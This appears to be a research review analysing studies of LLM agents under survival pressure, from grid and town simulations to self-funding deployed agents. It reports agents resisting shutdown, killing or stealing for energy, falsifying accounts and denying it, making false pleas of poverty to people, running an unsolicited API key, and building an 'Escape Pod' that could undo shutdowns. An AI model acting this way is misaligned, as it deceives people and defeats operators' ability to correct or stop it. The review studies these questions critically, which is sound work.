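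In the basic version, the prompt sets no goal and contains no instruction to stay alive, but it still clearly emphasizes survival. It states that agents without energy die and lists killing another agent as a way to get energy. At every step, it includes the agent's energy level, its age in "steps survived", its descendants and anyone who has attacked it, followed by a request for the agent's "thoughts and feelings".

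Agents alone on the grid collected far more energy than they needed. GPT-4.1 gathered nearly 3,000 units in 200 steps, although moving at every step would have used only 400. This isn't clearly power-seeking, because the agent had no task and nothing else to do. In a later experiment with up to 60 agents, GPT-4.1 mini agents mostly stopped moving once they had plenty of energy, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring.

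Masumori and Ikegami also found that agents reproduced without being told to, which they interpret as a sign of an intrinsic drive. They tested this only with GPT-4o mini. Most of its agents reproduced when they had barely more than the 150 units of energy required. An agent that reproduces with 155 units has 5 left, enough for two moves. Few of them died because food was plentiful, but reproducing with so little energy to spare is an odd choice for an agent with a strong survival instinct.

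### Two agents and no food

To test behaviour under extreme scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami put two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. An agent that stayed still could last about 20 steps. Killing its neighbour at the start would give it at most 20 more. They also ran a version that added one sentence to the prompt: "You are a player in a simulation game."

| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy | Shared when told it was a game |
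|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper doesn't give the number of trials, but it was almost certainly six per model and prompt. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the standard deviations are also consistent with six trials. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, averaged 2.83 shares with a standard deviation of 6.94, which is what one trial with 17 shares and five with none would produce.

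GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials, and in one of six when told in an extra sentence that the scenario was a game. If that sentence had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The results with no attacks are also uncertain, because a model with a one-in-three chance of attacking in each trial would make no attacks in six trials about 9% of the time.

Only GPT-4o had an attack rate of over 80%, although the abstract reports such rates "in the strongest models". GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. Of the larger models in the table, two attacked and two didn't, yet the conclusion says that larger models are more aggressive. The results fit a narrower claim, that some models sometimes kill for energy when the prompt offers killing as an option.

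### Treasure behind poison

In another test, Masumori and Ikegami told the agent to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. On the safe route, GPT-4o complied in every trial. When the prompt said that the route crossed poison and that stepping on it would soon kill the agent, compliance fell to 33.3%. GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed the same drop. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 100%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell only to 83.3%.

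Masumori and Ikegami conclude that self-preservation can override a task. But an agent that expects to die before it reaches the treasure has a reason to turn back even if it cares only about the treasure. The models that always complied averaged 6.7 in northward progress in the poison version, against 12.7 to 14 on the safe route, so they may well have died on the way. A better test would use a slow poison that kills the agent only after it has delivered the treasure, so that refusing to go would protect only the agent.

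Newer models have since replaced all eight that they tested, so these rates may not hold for current agents.

### Five towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger simulation, which ran for 15 days in spring 2026. It used five copies of a virtual town, each with ten agents. The agents had the same roles, rules and starting resources in every town, and more than 120 tools for actions ranging from voting to arson. Only the language models differed between towns. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used all four.

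Each agent had four needs (knowledge, self-care, energy and influence), scored from 0 to 100. Energy fell constantly, and the prompt warned in capital letters that the agent would die at 0%. Recharging cost credits. Every agent started with three credits and could get more by asking for them, stealing them or winning its neighbours' votes for a grant. Unlike the grid prompt, this one made survival a goal, defining the agents' "ultimate goal" as living, exploring and thriving, among other things.

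Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, a blog post by the company behind the project, gives these totals for punches, thefts and arson:

| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all dead after about 4 days) |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within 7 days) |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |

The numbers come from one run per town, which the company chose as representative. It says other runs had different numbers but similar outcomes. For the mixed town, the paper by Akkil and colleagues counts only 237 crimes. Emergence AI is also not a neutral observer. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026) describes it as a start-up that makes AI for businesses, and its blog post ends by arguing that autonomous AI needs formally verified safety architectures.

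The table gives little support to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, which presents the crimes as a means of survival. The Gemini agents committed the most crimes even though nobody in their town died, and the Claude agents all survived without committing any. Burning down a library also doesn't bring in credits for energy, although theft does.

A different need, influence, may explain some of the violence. The prompt listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to restore influence, though it added that physical violence was criminal. An agent low on influence could satisfy this built-in need by hitting someone. The designers had seen a similar risk with blogging, which also restored influence, and had a reviewing agent reject low-effort posts, but they left the reward for punching in place. Nobody ran a town without the influence need,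 so how much of the violence it caused, if any, is unknown.

### The Claude agents in the mixed town

The blog post reports that Claude agents, peaceful among themselves, began to intimidate and steal in the mixed town. According to Akkil and colleagues, only one Claude agent did so, in one episode. A Gemini agent called Flora had twice burned down the home of Kade, one of the town's two Claude agents. Kade then threatened Flora once and stole credits from Flora twice. These were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions, and the other Claude agent had none.

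Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift", meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms around it. The episode looks more like retaliation than a lasting change in norms, and neither has much to do with running out of energy. The Grok agents are stronger evidence that the other agents in a town affect an agent's conduct. Violations made up 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one, with the same needs and prompt in both. The comparison is small, with only three Grok agents in the mixed town and one published run.

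Crime in the mixed town levelled off late in the run. Akkil and colleagues suggest that restraint may have emerged, but seven of the ten agents died, which left fewer to commit crimes or suffer them.

### False pleas of poverty

Begging was the behaviour most clearly connected to the survival budget. Agents told their neighbours that they had no credits and would soon shut down, and asked each for one credit. Akkil and colleagues checked such claims against the towns' accounts. They confirmed 18 false claims in the Claude town, even though it had no crimes, compared with 7 in the mixed town, 4 in the Grok town and 3 in the Gemini town.

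These totals need some adjusting because one lie told to five neighbours counts as five, and the Claude agents' lies came from only a handful of episodes. The Claude agents also had more time to lie. Ten agents over 15 days is 150 agent-days, which gives a rate of 0.12 false pleas per agent-day. The Grok town had at most about 40 agent-days, so its rate was at least 0.10. The Gemini agents had the lowest rate, at 0.02.

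The agents collected credits under false pretences when they could already pay to recharge, which fits the definition of power-seeking. But they may have had motives other than fear of running out of energy. An agent trying to survive would have spent a credit to recharge, but one Grok agent with about 15 credits never did, even as it kept announcing that it was at 0% energy and dying.

### Agents that starved

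The GPT-5-mini agents broke almost no rules, but they failed to do what they needed to survive, and all of them died within a week. They cast no votes and made little use of the town, and only about a fifth of the standard tools had three or more users.

A falling energy level, a warning in capital letters and an explicit goal of living weren't enough to keep the agents alive. This is hard to reconcile with Masumori and Ikegami's suggestion that training on human text gives every model some kind of survival instinct. However, GPT-5-mini is a small model and may have struggled with 120 tools, so perhaps the agents had the motivation but not the skill.

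In the mixed town, a Gemini agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. In its diary, Mira described this as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Mira had also been one of the town's two most frequent offenders, so an agent that readily breaks rules does not necessarily want to keep running.

### A threat without a meter

A few sentences in a prompt can put an agent under survival pressure, even without an energy variable. *Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) has an agent manage a company's accounts and report its annual profit. The agent reads in its prompt that the board will replace it if the company makes consecutive losses. It also reads, as a secret, that nobody monitors what it does to the raw data.

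The company made money in 2020 and 2021 and lost money in the next three years. Lu and colleagues ran the scenario five times with each of four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.5. In all 20 runs, the agents reported the profitable years correctly. They reported false profits for 2022 in 7 runs, for 2023 in 10 and for 2024 in 14. They often overwrote the raw data too. When asked afterwards, every model except GLM-4.5 denied having changed anything.

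Some agents mentioned survival in their reasoning. Gemini wrote, "I had to, or I would have been decommissioned." But the profitable years are a poor control, because an agent has no reason to fake a profit when the company has already made one. The experiment lacked a condition in which the company loses money but the agent's job is safe. Some agents might fake the accounts there too, just to please the board. The rise from year to year is also ambiguous. The threat grew with each loss, but the agent's conversation history also contained its earlier false reports, which it may have kept copying.

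Lu and colleagues then built SurvivalBench, a benchmark of 1,000 dilemmas in which an AI system facing shutdown must choose between a lawful option that ends its operation and a harmful one that saves it. They asked 20 models for two answers, a "superficial" one to show users and "true inner thoughts" that nobody would see. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9% of its superficial answers and 92.7% of its inner ones. For Grok 4, the figures were 2.7% and 68.2%. Claude Opus 4.1 chose the harmful option in only 2.9% of its inner answers, but it refused to answer in almost a third of cases.

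These "inner thoughts" are simply more text that the prompt asked for. Asking for a public answer and a secret one all but requests that they differ. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish what a model's real thoughts are, and a simpler version of their own test shows how much the format matters. When three small models had to give just one answer, they chose harm much less often:

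| Model | Harmful choice in "inner thoughts" | Harmful choice in a single answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14.0% | 6.3% |

Lu and colleagues did not publish single-answer results for the large models with the most alarming scores. Rates of 4% to 8% would still be serious in an agent that runs a hospital, but they don't suggest most models will do anything to survive.

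Adding a few sentences to the prompt could raise the rate of harmful choices again. Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 8.2% to 46.4% when the prompt stressed that the mission mattered most and that an agent can't help anyone once it is shut down. It rose only to 14.6% when the prompt praised the agent's value to society. Instrumental convergence would predict the larger increase from the first prompt, which makes survival a means to the task. But that prompt also calls a switched-off agent a "useless entity", so the emotional wording may have contributed.

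Lu and colleagues could also shift the rate of harmful choices without changing the prompt. They found a direction in the models' internal activity that corresponds to self-preservation, and added or subtracted it while the model was writing. In one set of runs, adding it raised Qwen3-8B's rate from 8.8% to 29.2%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 3.1%. The same adjustment changed the other two models' rates by about one percentage point. So, at least in Qwen3-8B, a tendency toward self-preservation is already in the base model, and a scaffold can trigger it with or without an energy meter.

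### The role-play objection

Sceptics can reply that none of these agents was trying to survive. A language model continues text, and these prompts read like the openings of survival stories. In one trial on the grid, an agent announced, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack," which sounds like a line from a film.

Masumori and Ikegami argue against role-play on the grounds that GPT-4o attacked less when told it was in a game. If it had attacked only because it took the situation for a game, saying so should not have put it off. This does count against one version of the objection. But the energy rules were identical in both conditions, and a single sentence was apparently enough to remove most of the attacks. A behaviour that depends so much on how the prompt describes the scene looks more like playing a part than like a stable drive. (Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half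 the trials either way, so this may not be true of every model.)

The virtual town assigned roles more openly. Blackbox's role description included an instruction to "take what you can", and Anchor's included one to create conflict, if necessary through "physical confrontations". In the Grok town, the first violence in the published log came on the first day, probably before any agent was short of energy, when Blackbox punched Anchor and Anchor immediately hit back. The arson tool's description was also close to a stage direction, with an instruction to use it only "if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos".

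A related explanation is that the models imitate human survival stories. Masumori and Ikegami propose something similar when they attribute the behaviour to survival reasoning in human writing, so their disagreement with the sceptics is partly about whether to call a learned pattern an instinct. Human stories contain self-sacrifice as well as murder, so imitation could also explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in five of six trials. Imitation can explain either outcome after the fact, but it doesn't predict which one a given model will produce.

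The available tools matter too. An agent given a "steal" action can be expected to use it sometimes. Masumori and Ikegami tried softer wording than "attack and kill" and saw similar behaviour, so the exact phrase may not be important. Lu and colleagues removed the two options from 50 of their dilemmas and let five models propose their own actions. Between 70% and 94% of the plans were still harmful, although the prompt still included a request for secret thoughts. In the virtual towns, every agent had the same criminal tools, but the number of crimes ranged from 0 to 683, so the model also had a large influence on whether crimes happened.

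Role-play is a good reason to doubt that these agents have a lasting wish to survive, but a weaker reason to feel safe. An agent that falsifies accounts because it is playing a desperate employee has still falsified them. Agents such as OpenLife's, which must pay for their own computing, could likewise do real harm while playing a role. But if the scenario produces the behaviour, developers can do a lot to reduce it by rewriting the prompt, for example by leaving out the talk of death.

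### Removing the meter

None of these studies compares the same agents with and without an energy meter. *Survival at Any Cost?* comes closest, because it varies how much the meter matters. Four copies of a model have to survive for 13 turns, and each loses one unit of power per turn. They can draw on a shared battery or tap a forbidden grid that, according to the prompt, supplies hospitals and homes. In the scarce condition, they can all survive if each takes 2.5 units from the battery. In the other two conditions, they start with enough power to last the whole game.

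Scarcity made nearly half of the 11 models use the forbidden grid substantially more. This is the best evidence here that a survival budget can itself cause harm. But some models tapped the grid even when they had plenty of power, in one case up to 36 times in a single simulation. They may have been treating their energy level as a score, or stockpiling just in case. A few, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, almost never used the grid in any condition. The prompt also makes survival the main goal, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the energy meter from the effect of being told to survive.

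*MicroVerse* (2026) varies the pressure in a similar way, by taking 1, 2 or 3 units of water from each agent per time step. A simple program with perfect navigation survived for 300 steps at all three settings, so the task is possible at each of them. But the pilot has only three runs per setting, all with the same 25 characters, and even its control group loses water. *The Energy Society* (2026) takes energy from agents for every token they generate and changes one rule of the simulation at a time. It reports that agents in a competitive setting sometimes gave each other self-serving advice, but competition could produce that advice without any threat of death.

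The two-agent test on the grid would be easy to extend. One version could remove the energy level and the threat of death but keep the attack action. Another could show the energy level falling but promise that nothing happens at zero. A third could keep the threat of death but make killing the neighbour yield no energy. With about 40 trials per version instead of six, researchers could usually tell an attack rate of 50% from one of 20%. If GPT-4o still attacked without the energy level and the threat of death, the energy level would not be the cause. If it attacked only when killing brought in energy it needed, needing energy to survive would explain the attacks much better than the role would.

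## Deployed agents that must pay for their own computing

When a simulated agent runs out of energy, researchers can start it again at no cost. Since late 2024, developers have also been putting agents on the open internet with real money and real bills. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give the condition for such an agent to support itself:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

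E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period. The costs are model calls, outside tools, rented servers, payment fees and failed attempts. An agent that meets this condition no longer needs a sponsor, but whoever controls its server can still switch it off. Qu and colleagues reserve a higher level for agents that copy themselves to new servers faster than people can take the copies down.

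### Spore.fun's meme coins

Marvin Tong and a team at Phala Network, a cloud computing project, launched an early experiment called Spore.fun in December 2024. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) followed it for four months. Each agent paid for its computing by issuing a meme coin, a cryptocurrency that people buy mainly to speculate, and promoting it on the social network X. If the coin's total value reached $500,000, the agent could create offspring with slightly altered settings. If the coin did not reach that value within a set time, such as 14 days, the agent had to shut itself down.

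The second to fifth generations had 2, 6, 4 and 1 agents. By May 2025, only the original agent was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet. Automated traders had bought up the offspring's coins as soon as they appeared, leaving little for anyone else. Other users kept sending the agents insults until the agents stored them in memory and began to repeat them.

Spore.fun's agents had to pay for their own computing to survive, which rewarded them for generating hype. Their income came from speculators, some of whom probably lost money, so an agent could satisfy its survival drive while leaving its customers worse off. The agents ran on sealed hardware that even its owner could not look inside, but the developers kept a kill switch, and X could suspend the agents' accounts.

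### How OpenLife changed its scaffold

Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami, who ran the grid simulation in which GPT-4o attacked its neighbour, have since studied agents that need real money rather than simulated energy. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents that the team ran on the open internet for about twelve weeks from late March 2026. Two used Claude Sonnet 4.6, two used Gemini 3.1 Pro, one used GPT-5.4 and one used a small model on a local machine. None had an assigned task.

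The researchers started from OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that connects a language model to tools and messaging services. OpenClaw runs the model on a schedule, called a heartbeat. The model retains nothing between sessions, so OpenClaw gives it a few text files to read each time.

Masumori and colleagues added a survival budget that shrinks with every model call, and they count an empty balance as death. They also had each agent write the files that describe who it is and how it should act, while a background process suggested edits based on its memories. The first agent woke every five minutes and spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, it named itself sami and rewrote its identity file as a letter to "the next self who wakes up". An agent that can edit these files can also edit its own drives, which makes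 the agent harder to audit.

The third change removed a safety instruction. OpenClaw's default prompt described the model as a personal assistant with no independent goals and told it not to pursue "self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking". The replacement described the agent as "artificial life, living in the real world".

### More activity without the clause

Masumori and colleagues sorted about 10,500 of the agents' messages on the chat service Discord to see what changed. They counted a message as a reaction if someone had written within the previous 15 minutes, and as spontaneous otherwise. Nearly all the early messages were reactions. After the researchers removed the clause in late April, the spontaneous share rose steeply to a majority.

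But the researchers also removed the OpenClaw behavior that kept agents silent unless someone addressed them. The experiment measured how often agents spoke without being addressed, so this change alone could have produced much of the increase. Around the same time, the researchers merged each agent's separate conversations into one record and relabelled "Assistant" and "User" as "Self" and "Other". They acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these changes.

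The measure is also weak evidence about self-preservation, because it counts an agent's unprompted posting of a new song the same as an attempt to earn money.

The agent sami, writing as sami openlife in *My System Prompt Said 'Don't Try to Survive.'*, gives a somewhat different account. It says the change came on its fifth day, around 31 March, when a human showed it the clause and asked what should change. By then it had set 47 alarms to wake itself and applied for paid work. It recommended dropping the bans on self-preservation and resource acquisition but keeping those on replication and power-seeking, and it reports that the human agreed.

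Both dates could be right if the researchers changed sami's prompt first and the other agents' later. Sami would then have spent almost a month without the self-preservation ban before the group's activity jumped, making the other changes a more likely cause. It's also unclear whether the ban on power-seeking stayed in place for any of the agents. If it did, their later good behaviour is weaker evidence of how they would behave without it.

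sami argued that a developer who gives an agent a budget, a schedule and earning targets has already built in self-preservation, so forbidding it in the prompt is a contradiction. This seems right. If sami's account is accurate, the clause was also doing little to restrain it. But the developer could resolve the contradiction by removing the budget pressure instead of the ban. Asking the agent which of its restrictions to lift makes that solution less likely to come up, and sami itself noted that an AI asking for fewer restrictions is a warning sign.

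### Six hundred dollars and a book of essays

Each agent was supposed to live on $600 and whatever it could earn. In *Week 1* (2026), sami openlife reported having $499 left and no income. The earlier article gives the same balance for day 5, which implies that the agent spent about $20 a day. At that rate, $600 would last about a month.

No agent earned enough to support itself, so from 9 May Masumori and colleagues paid a basic income of $15 a day. They blame the failure partly on the scaffold, which wasn't yet good enough at sustained work, and partly on an internet built for humans. Phone checks and CAPTCHAs kept the agents out, and platforms blocked their attempts to make money. On day 85, a stranger bought a book of sami's essays for $5, a third of one day's basic income. This was the first money an agent had earned outside any task the researchers assigned.

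The agents don't seem to have focused only on survival either. One of them, uro, composed more than a thousand pieces of music. Masumori and colleagues observe that a language model can be good at solving problems it is given but much worse at finding the problems it needs to solve to keep going.

The agents' own accounts of their finances are unreliable. On day 79, the agent samiopenlife wrote in *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* that its budget was $30 a day. The $2,370 is exactly 79 × $30, so it looks like the daily budget multiplied by the number of days rather than a record of spending. By the researchers' figures, the agent could have received at most $600 plus 36 days at $15, or $1,140. The $50 came from a job for a client, and the researchers may have left it out because someone arranged the job. *Conversable Complexity* (2026), a paper on groups of language-model agents, recommends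 checking such self-reports against other evidence.

These errors matter more because sami uses the post to ask readers for money. It writes that "if nothing changes, the budget runs out and I stop", although the researchers had been paying it a daily allowance for five weeks. It also advertises a collection of essays as the result of a year's thought, when it was 11 weeks old. These claims resemble the false pleas of poverty in the virtual towns, except that real people could have paid. They would have misled anyone who sent money, though they may have been mistakes, since sami depends on its files to know anything about its past and the researchers could in principle have ended the allowance.

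### The emailed key

The agent liv received an unsolicited email containing an API key, a password that gives a program access to an online service. It ran a command with the key before checking whether the sender was legitimate. Masumori and colleagues say the result wasn't catastrophic. Afterwards the agents began recording how much they trusted each contact, and one of them exposed a fraudulent job marketplace and warned the others.

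Agents without a survival budget also follow instructions from strangers, so we can't conclude that the budget caused this incident. A budget could make the problem worse, because an agent short of computing has a reason to accept free access to a service. The researchers could test this with a harmless key by sending the same email to agents with full and nearly empty balances.

### The Escape Pod

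The agents also built tools to vouch for and rescue one another. In their Web of Trust, they sign digital fingerprints of each other's memories, which makes it harder for a human to pose as one of them. Under their Escape Pod protocol, if an agent's server fails, the other agents must agree that it has failed before an encrypted copy of the agent may move elsewhere.

Masumori and colleagues present this as mutual aid. Companies make similar arrangements for their websites, with backups and spare servers, and these are uncontroversial. The need for agreement also prevents a single agent from moving a copy on its own.

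However, the same protocol could undo a deliberate shutdown. From outside, a crashed server looks much like one its operator has switched off, and the published description includes no step where the agents ask a human which happened. Qu and colleagues' definition of a self-sovereign agent includes the ability to move or copy itself so that no single party can easily shut it down. The clause the researchers removed had prohibited both self-preservation and replication.

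It is harder to say whether the Escape Pod goes beyond what the agents' task needs, and so counts as power-seeking, because they had no task apart from persisting. But "self-preservation infrastructure" seems the more accurate description of what the protocol does, whatever the agents' reasons for building it. Mutual aid doesn't make the protocol any safer for the operator, because an operator who switched off one agent would have to deal with five others trying to restore it.

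How much this matters depends on who holds the decryption key, who pays for the new server and whether the operator has a veto. The protocol could still protect the agents from crashes if they had to treat a signed shutdown notice as final. The present risk is small because people pay for the agents' computing, and Masumori and colleagues report no case of a copy moving.

### Can dependence make an agent safer?

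Masumori and colleagues suggest that a drive to survive could help with alignment if the agent depends on others. An OpenLife agent needs money and repairs from humans, accounts on platforms and recognition from its peers. If it damages those relationships, it puts its survival at risk. The researchers report that they haven't seen the agents pursue harmful escalation, capture resources or try to bypass containment.

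The argument has some force only while the agent can't replace what it depends on. An agent that wants to survive has a reason to please its host, but also to find a second host in case the first one fails, which the Escape Pod would provide. Dependence also protects only the people the agent needs to keep happy. Spore.fun's agents depended entirely on speculators, so they had a reason to keep speculators excited but not to save them from losses.

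The lack of serious harm in OpenLife is weak evidence for the argument. Humans controlled the agents' money, monitored them and could stop any of them, so escape would have been difficult. The researchers say the record does not guarantee safety. They also didn't hide the experiment from the agents, and several agents discussed it. The paper draws on about 70,000 model turns but describes no systematic search for harmful behaviour. The experiment also had no comparison group of agents without a budget.

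The basic income also removed much of the pressure the trial was meant to study, because for roughly the second half of the twelve weeks, an agent that earned nothing still received money the next day.

### Automaton's four tiers

The developer Sigil Wen announced a harsher design on 17 February 2026, in a post that Bankless quotes. The description of Conway Research's *Automaton* presents it as an open-source agent that has to earn its own existence. When it first starts, it creates a cryptocurrency wallet and begins working on an instruction from its creator. At every step, the scaffold shows the model its balance and its current survival tier:

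| Tier | What happens |
|---|---|
| Normal | The agent uses a frontier model and wakes often |
| Low compute | It switches to a cheaper model, wakes less often and drops non-essential tasks |
| Critical | It uses the model as little as possible while "seeking any path to revenue" |
| Dead | The balance is zero and the agent stops |

A "constitution" of three laws limits what the agent may do for money. The first forbids harming people, including financially, and explicitly takes priority over the agent's survival. If the agent is unsure whether an action would cause harm, it must not take that action. The second law requires it to earn its living through honest work. Under the third, it must not deceive, but it owes strangers nothing. The agent can edit its own code but not the constitution, and its creator can inspect every change.

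### Any path to revenue

The constitution limits "any path to revenue" to honest paths. But a language model has to apply that limit, and by the critical tier the scaffold has already replaced the frontier model with a cheaper one and restricted its use. The agent is therefore likely to have its poorest judgement when it has the most to gain from breaking the rules. COAI Research makes a related point in the title of one part of its critique, "A Constitution Is Not Alignment".

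A developer who tests only the frontier model therefore won't know how the agent behaves when it is nearly out of money. The difference in behavior could be large. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave ten models the same office tasks, two of the models accounted for two-thirds of the shortcuts.

A survival budget can also make an agent take the wrong risks, even if it reasons perfectly. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents Under Resource Constraints* (Ornia et al.) analyses how the need to survive changes an agent's choices and puts them in conflict with the aims of the person it works for. Suppose an agent has $1 and must pay a $2 bill tomorrow. One job pays $0.50 for certain, and another has a 10% chance of paying $3 and otherwise pays nothing. The first job is worth more on average ($0.50 against $0.30), but only the second could cover the bill, so an agent trying to survive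 takes the second.

If the same agent had $2.10, it might refuse a bet that wins $5 nine times out of ten and otherwise loses $0.20, because a loss would leave it unable to pay. An owner who wanted to make money would prefer the opposite choice in both cases. The gamble is more worrying when it can also harm other people. For instance, a fine for spamming would not deter an agent that expects to have no money left tomorrow.

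A small experiment suggests that agents may deceive people even when they aren't desperate. In *Asking agents to make money to survive*, Chopra told two agents to make money "by any means necessary" or die, and used a language model to simulate the internet around them. One agent believed it had 10,000 tokens left. It kept reminding itself to stay within the law, made no money and declared, "I'd rather die honest at 418 tokens than rich by breaking verification systems". The other, which had a million tokens, invented a name, date of birth, address and work experience to apply for online jobs.

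Each agent was run only once, and the one with more tokens had more opportunities to misbehave. Both also suspected early on that their world was simulated, which may have affected their behavior. Still, the result is a reason to test Automaton's normal tier as carefully as its critical one.

Conway Research could remove the critical tier and instead suspend the agent when its money runs low, until its creator decides whether to add more. The software already has a command for adding funds. This change would remove the agent's desperate last stage, but it would also give up full independence from humans, the project's main selling point.

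### Two weeks of sales proposals

Wen said in a February interview, as summarized in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), that thousands of agents were already running and competing for revenue. But the agent in the best-documented case earned nothing in 14 days, according to a user's report that vmxd recounts in *An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0. The Engineering Was Real*. The post doesn't name the software, but the slogan it quotes closely matches Automaton's.

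The agent completed 276 goals and earned nothing. It spent $39.26 on model calls, or about 14 cents per goal. Many of the goals were to write sales documents for customers it didn't have, including "live proposal batch #265". vmxd concludes that survival pressure doesn't create customers and only produces busywork. The agent could write a proposal by itself, but it needed a buyer to make a sale. This looks more like a lack of ability than a dangerous goal, though the agent would have been spamming people if it had emailed all those proposals to strangers.

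Other agents under the same kind of pressure also did little to avoid shutdown. build or die's *The Graveyard* lists 66 agents from a similar service, with each one's last words. Most had run out of money, and users had stopped some of the others. One agent had spent 60 cycles writing the date to a file, reading it back and sleeping for five minutes.

Wen argues that it is safer to develop autonomous agents openly than behind closed doors. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied that agents like these increase the "feedback distance" between humans and AI. His immediate complaint was that they produce slop instead of solving people's problems, which describes the two weeks of unwanted proposals well. Open code makes the critical tier easier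 to criticize, but it also lets anyone run a copy with a different constitution.

### Copies that have to earn

Automaton's design also lets a successful agent reproduce. The parent rents a new machine, funds the child's wallet and writes its starting instruction. The child inherits the constitution unchanged, but the starting instruction can vary. If agents that interpret the constitution's laws loosely earn more, they can afford more children, and their approach may spread without any agent intending it. Selection had a similar effect on Shkolnikov's simulated bacteria, which developed an exploit although nobody had given them an objective.

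There is no good public evidence that Automaton has reproduced in this way. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (September 2026) describes its own system as the first self-replicating economic agent to buy computing on a commercial market. This suggests the researchers knew of no Automaton that had done so, although they also seem to have overlooked Spore.fun's offspring, which ran on rented hardware.

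So far, these agents have been limited mainly by their inability to earn enough to pay for their computing. As evidence, Qu and colleagues cited the Remote Labor Index in April 2026, a test on real freelance projects in which the best agents had produced acceptable work only 2.5% of the time. By November, Anthropic was reporting a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. An agent with those skills would still have to find customers and get past the phone checks, and a stronger model may cost more to run. But OpenLife's agents and the first Automatons used older models, so their failure to earn money is a poor guide to what newer agents could do.

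## Emotion states and the emotion representations inside the model

A scaffold can store a mood as easily as a money balance, but the mood has an effect only if code or the language model uses it to change the agent's behavior.

### A mood written in words

The agent that Buscaroli and Tamburini (2026) describe in *Feeling First, Speaking Second* plays characters in conversations and keeps its mood as a short description in a database. It runs on a small language model with four billion weights, which the scaffold calls several times per turn:

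1. **Interpretation** restates the user's message, and the scaffold uses the result to search the agent's memories.
2. **State update** rewrites the mood, for example from "anxious" to "terrified", along with a description of the relationship with the user.
3. **Planning** chooses a tactic for the turn.
4. **Appraisal** writes a private monologue that expresses the mood.
5. **Formulation** combines the plan and the monologue into a reply.

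In this cycle, the agent plans first, then feels, then speaks. The planning prompt includes the relationship but not the mood, so the mood mainly affects how the agent talks and has little influence on what it tries to achieve.

Buscaroli and Tamburini tested two characters: Luca, a cynical intellectual at his first therapy session, and Mario, an innocent worker under police interrogation. Judge models rated 54 turns on a scale of 1 to 5. The monologues averaged 4.78 in both scenes. This isn't surprising, because the appraisal prompt tells the model to justify whatever mood it receives. The replies scored 4.20 in therapy but 3.50 in the interrogation, where Mario stuck to the plan and seemed too calm for an innocent man under arrest.

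Buscaroli and Tamburini consider this calm a flaw. They propose moving appraisal ahead of planning, so that a terrified agent could no longer plan to be calm and cooperative. This makes sense for a fictional character, but in an agent that controls money or email, it would let a mood alter its aims as well as its tone.

The private monologue also gives the agent something to conceal. The model's formulation prompt includes the question, "What part must I hide or reshape to achieve my goal?" Buscaroli and Tamburini warn that this gives the system a capacity for deceit, and that intense simulated emotions could lead a model to break its safety rules to stay in character. They didn't test a version without the mood, so it isn't clear how much difference the mood made.

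### A mood made of four numbers

Code can also turn a mood into action without relying on a language model to interpret it. In *Persona, Ego, Shadow, and Self* (2026), Litchiowong proposes a mood for reinforcement learning agents that consists of four numbers:

A_t = [valence, arousal, tension, recent events]

Tension accumulates from prediction errors and unmet needs. At each step, the agent updates its mood with

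A_{t+1} = α ⊙ A_t + β ⊙ g(r_t, δ_t, φ(s_t))

Here g is a small neural network that takes the latest reward r_t, the prediction error δ_t and the striking features φ(s_t) of the agent's surroundings. The symbol ⊙ means each of the four numbers has its own multiplier. α sets how much of the old mood remains, and β sets how much new events change it.

A component called Shadow then turns the mood into an exploration temperature:

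T = exp(w · A_t + b)

A higher temperature makes the agent's choices more random. Suppose tension starts at 0, α is 0.9, β is 0.1 and g outputs 1 after every failure. After ten failures, tension is 0.65. If w is 2 for tension and 0 for the other numbers, and b is 0, the temperature rises from 1 to 3.7.

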